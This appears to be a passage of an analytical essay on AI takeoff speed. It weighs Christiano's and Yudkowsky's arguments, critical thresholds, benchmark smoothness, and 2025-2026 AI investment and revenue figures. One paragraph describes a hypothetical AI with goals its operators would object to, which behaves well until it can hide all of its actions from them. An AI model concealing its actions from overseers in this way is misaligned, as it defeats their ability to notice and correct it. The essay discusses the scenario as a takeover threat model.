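How much this reply helps depends on what is scarce. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a tenth of a worker's day, and a worker costs 100 coins a day. AI learns the tasks one at a time and does them for almost nothing.

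| Tasks AI can do | Labour cost per job | Jobs one worker can finish in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 |
| 8 | 20 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No limit |

Automating each task saves another 10 coins per job, so an employer with a fixed amount of work sees no jump in value. But if the employer has much more work than its workers can do, the last few tasks matter much more than the first few. Automating the ninth task doubles the number of jobs each worker can finish, and after the tenth, the number of workers no longer limits output.

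Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects the last step to be less dramatic than this. He thinks that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be improving its output only a little. In the example, employers could give AI the tenth task while it still did the task badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, replies that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at the board game Go.

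AI might also have to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace anyone, and by then it could be far better than people at some parts. For example, self-driving cars safe enough to be allowed on the roads might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when these cars become common. AI Impacts points out that people can usually use a machine for what it does well before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. It concedes that this doesn't work for everything, since a driver can't acquire a computer's speed.

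Some recent evidence suggests that AI's ability varies a lot between tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long tasks would take a person and finds the task length at which models succeed 50% or 80% of the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on these tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On real research work, AI could complete only much shorter tasks than forecast. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear right answer, whereas real work is messier. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it may not apply to one of the leading companies.

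### Christiano's case for weaker versions first

Christiano made a closely related argument in an essay of February 2018, the same month AI Impacts published its page. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that one will already have transformed the world. He calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3 to 4% he considered normal.

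Part of his reasoning is a financial version of the falling-costs model. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. Suppose the weaker AI would earn $2 trillion a year. Having it six months sooner would be worth up to $1 trillion, which would pay for a lot of weaker AI.

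He combines this with two claims about technology in general. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it would be, the more people work on it. On this view, the Wright brothers had few competitors because the first aeroplanes weren't worth much. He thinks the Go program AlphaGo improved so quickly because DeepMind, a large AI laboratory, had moved into a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. Such rapid improvement would be much harder to repeat in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

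Christiano accepts that there are exceptions, such as projects with an enormous fixed cost that nobody can avoid by building a smaller or less efficient version. He also guesses that about a tenth of the progress on algorithms that people care about comes from big jumps, and the rest from fairly smooth improvement. He wouldn't be surprised if a project picked out because it succeeded had returned ten times what it cost.

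The hardest case for Christiano is probably human evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans have been to the moon. Christiano and AI Impacts both answer that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so our usefulness at them could appear suddenly as a side effect. Companies, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky objects that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small design change that improved performance across a huge range of tasks, so such changes exist for AI developers to find too.

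### Yudkowsky's case for steps that money misses

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay in a long written discussion with him in 2021. He doesn't dispute that powerful AI will have predecessors, but he argues that a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have much less than 10% of the impact. For example, nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

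Investors also have to know where to put their money. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's view rules out valuable secrets. If most people overlooked a key approach, one company could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million, even if the rest of the industry was spending trillions on something slightly different. The world spent plenty on ways to travel in 1903, but very little of that money went to the Wright brothers.

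Even if investors find the right approach, it may involve steps that more money can't speed up. Yudkowsky thinks core research teams often stop benefiting from extra people at around 50. That limit would let the first team keep its lead even though its rivals would gladly pay to catch up.

He also doubts that weaker AI will earn the profits that Christiano's argument needs. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little value if getting permission to sell it takes years. He therefore expects the world economy to stay close to its trend until AI is powerful enough to get around human institutions, and by then it would be too late. If he is right, the inferior version may never earn six months of enormous profits, so there would be less reason to spend money building it early.

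In another of his examples, which involves no buyers, an AI has goals that its operators would object to. It would behave well if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, because the operators would notice the rest, but it might act on those goals if it could hide everything. A small improvement in concealment could therefore cause a large change in behaviour. AI Impacts' argument doesn't apply to a threshold like this, because it depends on people wanting to reach the threshold and investing to get there. Here the AI gains from crossing it, and everyone else would invest in preventing that.

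Yudkowsky's view can easily explain almost anything afterwards, but Christiano's has a similar weakness. It depends on whether a field is crowded, and people can draw a field's boundaries in different places. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but more were working on flight if you count balloons and airships. If a small team made a breakthrough in AI tomorrow, someone could say that AI was a crowded field and the theory had failed, or that the team's subfield was empty and the theory had held. To avoid this, Christiano would have to name the field in advance. He has partly done so by saying that it should at least include the use of AI to automate AI research.

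Others in the same series of discussions disagreed about how much we can learn from the history of technology. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, started from a chance of about 5% that a technology would have a sudden large impact, and saw nothing about AI that should change this much. Rob Bensinger, who mostly sided with Yudkowsky, thought that such averages stop being useful once you know what you are building, just as it doesn't matter that most shops don't sell books if you are already in a bookshop. He argued that general intelligence, unlike boats or buildings, has already let one species, humans, take over the world.

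I would trust the average more if we knew less about AI, and the analogy with humans more if we knew why humans succeeded.

### Critical thresholds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more recent version of the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little uranium can raise the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. The reaction then keeps growing instead of dying out, although the physics of each collision is the same.

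AI could behave in a similar way if each advance makes further advances easier. Suppose each one leads, on average, to k more. For k below 1, a single advance eventually produces a total of

1/(1 − k)

advances, counting itself. That is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. If k is 1.001, there is no limit.

But progress can still be slow just after crossing this threshold. With k at 1.001, the number of advances per round takes about 700 rounds to double. A round takes a tiny fraction of a second in a nuclear reaction, but if a round of AI research takes a week, that doubling takes more than 13 years. The speed depends on how long a round takes and how far k rises above 1, and we can't infer either from the analogy with neutrons.

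Yudkowsky and Soares also think there was probably a threshold between chimpanzees and humans, since human brains are only three or four times larger and otherwise quite similar. AI companies can increase the size of their models by much more than that. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, a thousandfold increase in four years. If AI needed only a fourfold increase in size to cross a similar threshold, one new model could provide it. But AI has already been through several fourfold increases without anything like the change from chimpanzees to humans, so size alone is probably not enough.

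They suggest other things that could be missing, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and emphasise that nobody knows where the thresholds are. This is a problem for AI Impacts' argument, since competition can't offset a gain that nobody expects. However, AI companies already know that memory and AI that builds better AI could be valuable, though they may misjudge how valuable.

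Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to be deadly whether it arrives quickly or slowly, so their main claim doesn't depend on sudden progress. They think thresholds mainly reduce the time people have to respond.

### Why smooth benchmark scores may mislead

Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, gives a reason why graphs of AI performance can be smoother than progress in the technology itself. Many of these graphs are fairly smooth, but that alone doesn't settle the question.

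Greenblatt's example comes from ImageNet, a test in which programs identify what is in a photograph. Programs are usually scored by how often the right answer isn't among their five best guesses. Batch normalisation, a method that makes neural networks easier to train, was a relatively big advance, and he thinks removing it would greatly harm later systems. Yet the system in the paper that introduced it reduced the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. He suspects the researchers stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record.

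Suppose the method could have reduced the error rate to 4% with more work. Other researchers would then have collected the rest of the gain over the next few years, and the graph would show several small improvements instead of one large one. (Researchers don't always stop early. Greenblatt thinks that residual networks, another advance, did beat the record by a lot, because it was easy to do.)

Researchers put less effort into a benchmark than they could, because a narrow win earns them nearly as much credit as a wide one. This is almost the opposite of the gun example, where a large prize attracts extra effort. A company that could earn billions more from a much better model has no such reason to stop at a narrow win. Smooth progress on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when the stakes are higher.

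Readers of Greenblatt's post disagreed about how far this argument applies. One thought that filling in the early part of a graph doesn't make the last step before human-level AI less sudden. Another expected the same incentives to apply until the end, with many people working hard for tiny improvements in a fairly mature technology.

### Spending and revenue in 2025 and 2026

Financial data are a better test than benchmark scores, since the argument is about costs and value. If the argument applies to AI, companies should be spending heavily on the gains they expect, and their spending should rise with the value or before it does.

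Spending on AI clearly came before the revenue. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle made $241 billion of capital investments in 2024 and were on track for more than $400 billion in 2025. OpenAI expected revenue of just over $13 billion in 2025, and Anthropic about $4.7 billion. The five companies' investment was therefore more than 20 times the two developers' combined expected revenue. The comparison is loose, because the five companies are separate businesses from the developers and have other customers and other uses for their data centres. But spending on this scale is hard to explain unless the companies expected a large gain.

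Revenue then grew much faster than the developers had planned. For 2026, Anthropic was aiming for $15 billion and OpenAI for $30 billion. According to The Business Times' *The AI boom is threatened by an epidemic of unreliable numbers*, Anthropic reportedly told investors that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter and was profitable on its own adjusted measure. OpenAI's position is less clear. It took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. Axios then reported revenue of $70 billion, and a week later, in early October, the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion. Both of these last figures are presumably annual rates.

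At those rates, the two developers were earning between $117 billion and $137 billion a year by the autumn. Even if the five companies doubled their capital spending in 2026, they would spend only about six or seven times that amount. Value had started to catch up with costs, which had risen first.

Companies' spending on data centres ahead of revenue fits AI Impacts' argument fairly well, but it would also happen if AI were simply a good investment, because data centres last for years and companies have to pay for them before earning anything from them. To tell whether the spending has offset the gain, we would need to know what the data centres earn over their lifetimes and how much users gain beyond what they pay.

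The unplanned growth is harder to reconcile with the argument, because companies decide how much to spend based on what they expect to earn. Anthropic earned more in three months than it had aimed to earn all year. Its rivals can respond by spending more, but in the meantime someone gets more value than they paid for.

Investors don't seem to expect competition to remove all of the profit. In August 2026, Asianet Newsable reported private-market valuations of $1.12 trillion for Anthropic and about $883 billion for OpenAI. If free entry were going to compete away all the profit, a company should be worth about what it would cost to build another one, which is presumably much less. But these valuations could be wrong. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" in November, even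 after sharp falls.

Borrowing has helped pay for the race. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, a Chinese-language news report on the same Bank of England findings, adds that this is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. With so much credit available, a shortage of money is less likely to limit the competition.

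It also means that companies have committed to costs before knowing the value. The cloud companies' exposure exceeds $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). If AI revenue is lower than expected, the spending could exceed the gain, as it did with the Great Eastern.

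Some of the cost may fall on people outside the industry. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November, World Journal reports, the Bank thought AI companies' borrowing could be large enough to raise real interest rates around the world. A family with a more expensive mortgage would then be paying a small part of the cost of the race, and that part would not appear in AI companies' accounts.

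Some of what AI companies spend is a gain to others rather than a cost to society, though. Scarce researchers can earn higher pay, as the gunsmiths did, and chipmakers can charge higher prices. In 2021 Christiano estimated that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was charging about ten times what its chips cost to make. If that were still true, nine-tenths of what companies pay for its chips would be a gain to Nvidia. Christiano expected competition to reduce this markup, which would eventually shrink Nvidia's gain.

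Economic inertia can also make value rise slowly, regardless of cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2026 that he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but that the economy has a lot of inertia. People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. Christiano could cite this as a gradual rise in value, though Yudkowsky could equally cite it as an example of institutions holding back AI's effects until AI can get around them.

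### When AI does the research

In AI Impacts' argument, effort is something that people have to pay for. AI could make research much cheaper, and it isn't obvious how that would affect the offset.

If research became ten times cheaper for everyone, competition could still use up the gain, because rivals would keep spending as long as there was profit left to compete for. The technology would improve faster, but the winner wouldn't necessarily be any richer.

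The outcome is different if only one company has the cheaper research. In the all-pay auction from earlier, a firm that can do research at a tenth of its rival's cost keeps 90 of the 100 coins on average. The rival would be unlikely to win even if it spent its whole budget, so it mostly doesn't try. A company that used its best AI internally, without selling access to it, might have this advantage for a while.

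Rapidly falling costs also allow bigger bargains, as in the falling-costs model. If AI cut a research project's cost by 90% between reviews, the project could be worth ten times its cost by the time anyone started it. Companies could review their projects more often, but they can't build data centres or hire people at every review.

Delays in catching up may matter most late in AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes early AI systems speeding up AI research a little, later ones speeding it up more, and nearly human-level ones doing most of the research. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year. Each step would still have a slightly worse predecessor, as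 Christiano expects, but a rival that needed eighteen months to build a data centre would miss nearly all the doublings.

More ideas may not be enough for this to happen, because researchers also need chips to test them. If AI produced ten times as many promising ideas and the number of chips stayed the same, companies would bid up the price of chips, and the chips' owners would get much of the gain. AI Impacts objects more generally that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and powerful enough to dominate the world. It would take this possibility more seriously if models based on measurements of the loop predicted very fast growth.

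### How long a lead might last

In the RAND simulations, a temporary lead in AI sometimes faded and sometimes grew enormously. Sytsma finds that leads fade when imitation and the difficulty of rapid investment outweigh the feedback that makes leads grow.

Self-improving AI is one way for a lead to grow in the model, but a lead can also grow without it. Reinvesting extra income in hardware can be enough, and so can wider use of AI, if the leader learns from that use and builds better AI. A country could therefore lose its chance to catch up without any sudden change in AI's abilities.

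Whether a rival can offset a lead by spending more depends on what caused the lead. Sytsma finds that a follower can delay or prevent a lead that comes from investment and wider use, especially by acting while the gap is still small. A lead that comes from AI rapidly improving AI is generally much harder to stop once it is under way. So AI Impacts' argument is more plausible for the ordinary economic race than for a race in self-improvement, at least after the self-improvement race has started. Before then, rivals who foresee it can still compete for the lead.

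The model assumes that the AI works reliably and does what its owners want. If advanced AI were hard to control, the leader might have to slow down or might lose control of its systems, so being ahead could be worth much less or even be harmful.

### Observations that would favour each side

Christiano has said he would be surprised to see research worth much more than it cost, except in a few cases selected for their success. He also thinks that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, we should sometimes see products worth $100 billion a year come out of nowhere too. A small team that earned that much from an approach nobody else had funded would be good evidence for Yudkowsky. Anthropic's growth has been extraordinary, but it isn't an example because the company was already one of the best known in a crowded field.

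However, the growth was faster than Christiano seems to have expected. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, might start at less than $10 million a year and then double annually, reaching about $320 million by 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was a major reason Anthropic overtook OpenAI. If even a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from coding, the company was earning about 20 times the projected $320 million a year from coding. Income can grow this quickly without a single large jump, so this is stronger evidence against his estimate of the speed than against his belief that weaker versions come first.

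Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Capital spending by the five cloud companies, which isn't the same as research spending, rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025. That growth is much closer to the gradual build-up he had in mind.

Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. We couldn't yet conclude much from its absence, because both expect the economy to look fairly normal for some time.

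The most useful test of AI Impacts' claim about costs would be whether the leading companies' profits fall once rivals have had time to respond. If these companies keep earning far more than their investments would normally return, competition hasn't offset the gain. If their profits fall because chips, power and researchers cost more to provide, competition has offset it. But if profits fall because AI has become very cheap to use, the gain has gone to users, and value may still have jumped.

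Each year of smooth progress is slight evidence for Christiano's view. Suppose he gives a 95% chance that next year will pass without a sudden jump, and Yudkowsky gives 80%. If no jump occurs, the odds should move towards Christiano by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Five such years would move them by a factor of about 2.4. There may be no decisive evidence for Yudkowsky's view until the jump he fears has already happened.
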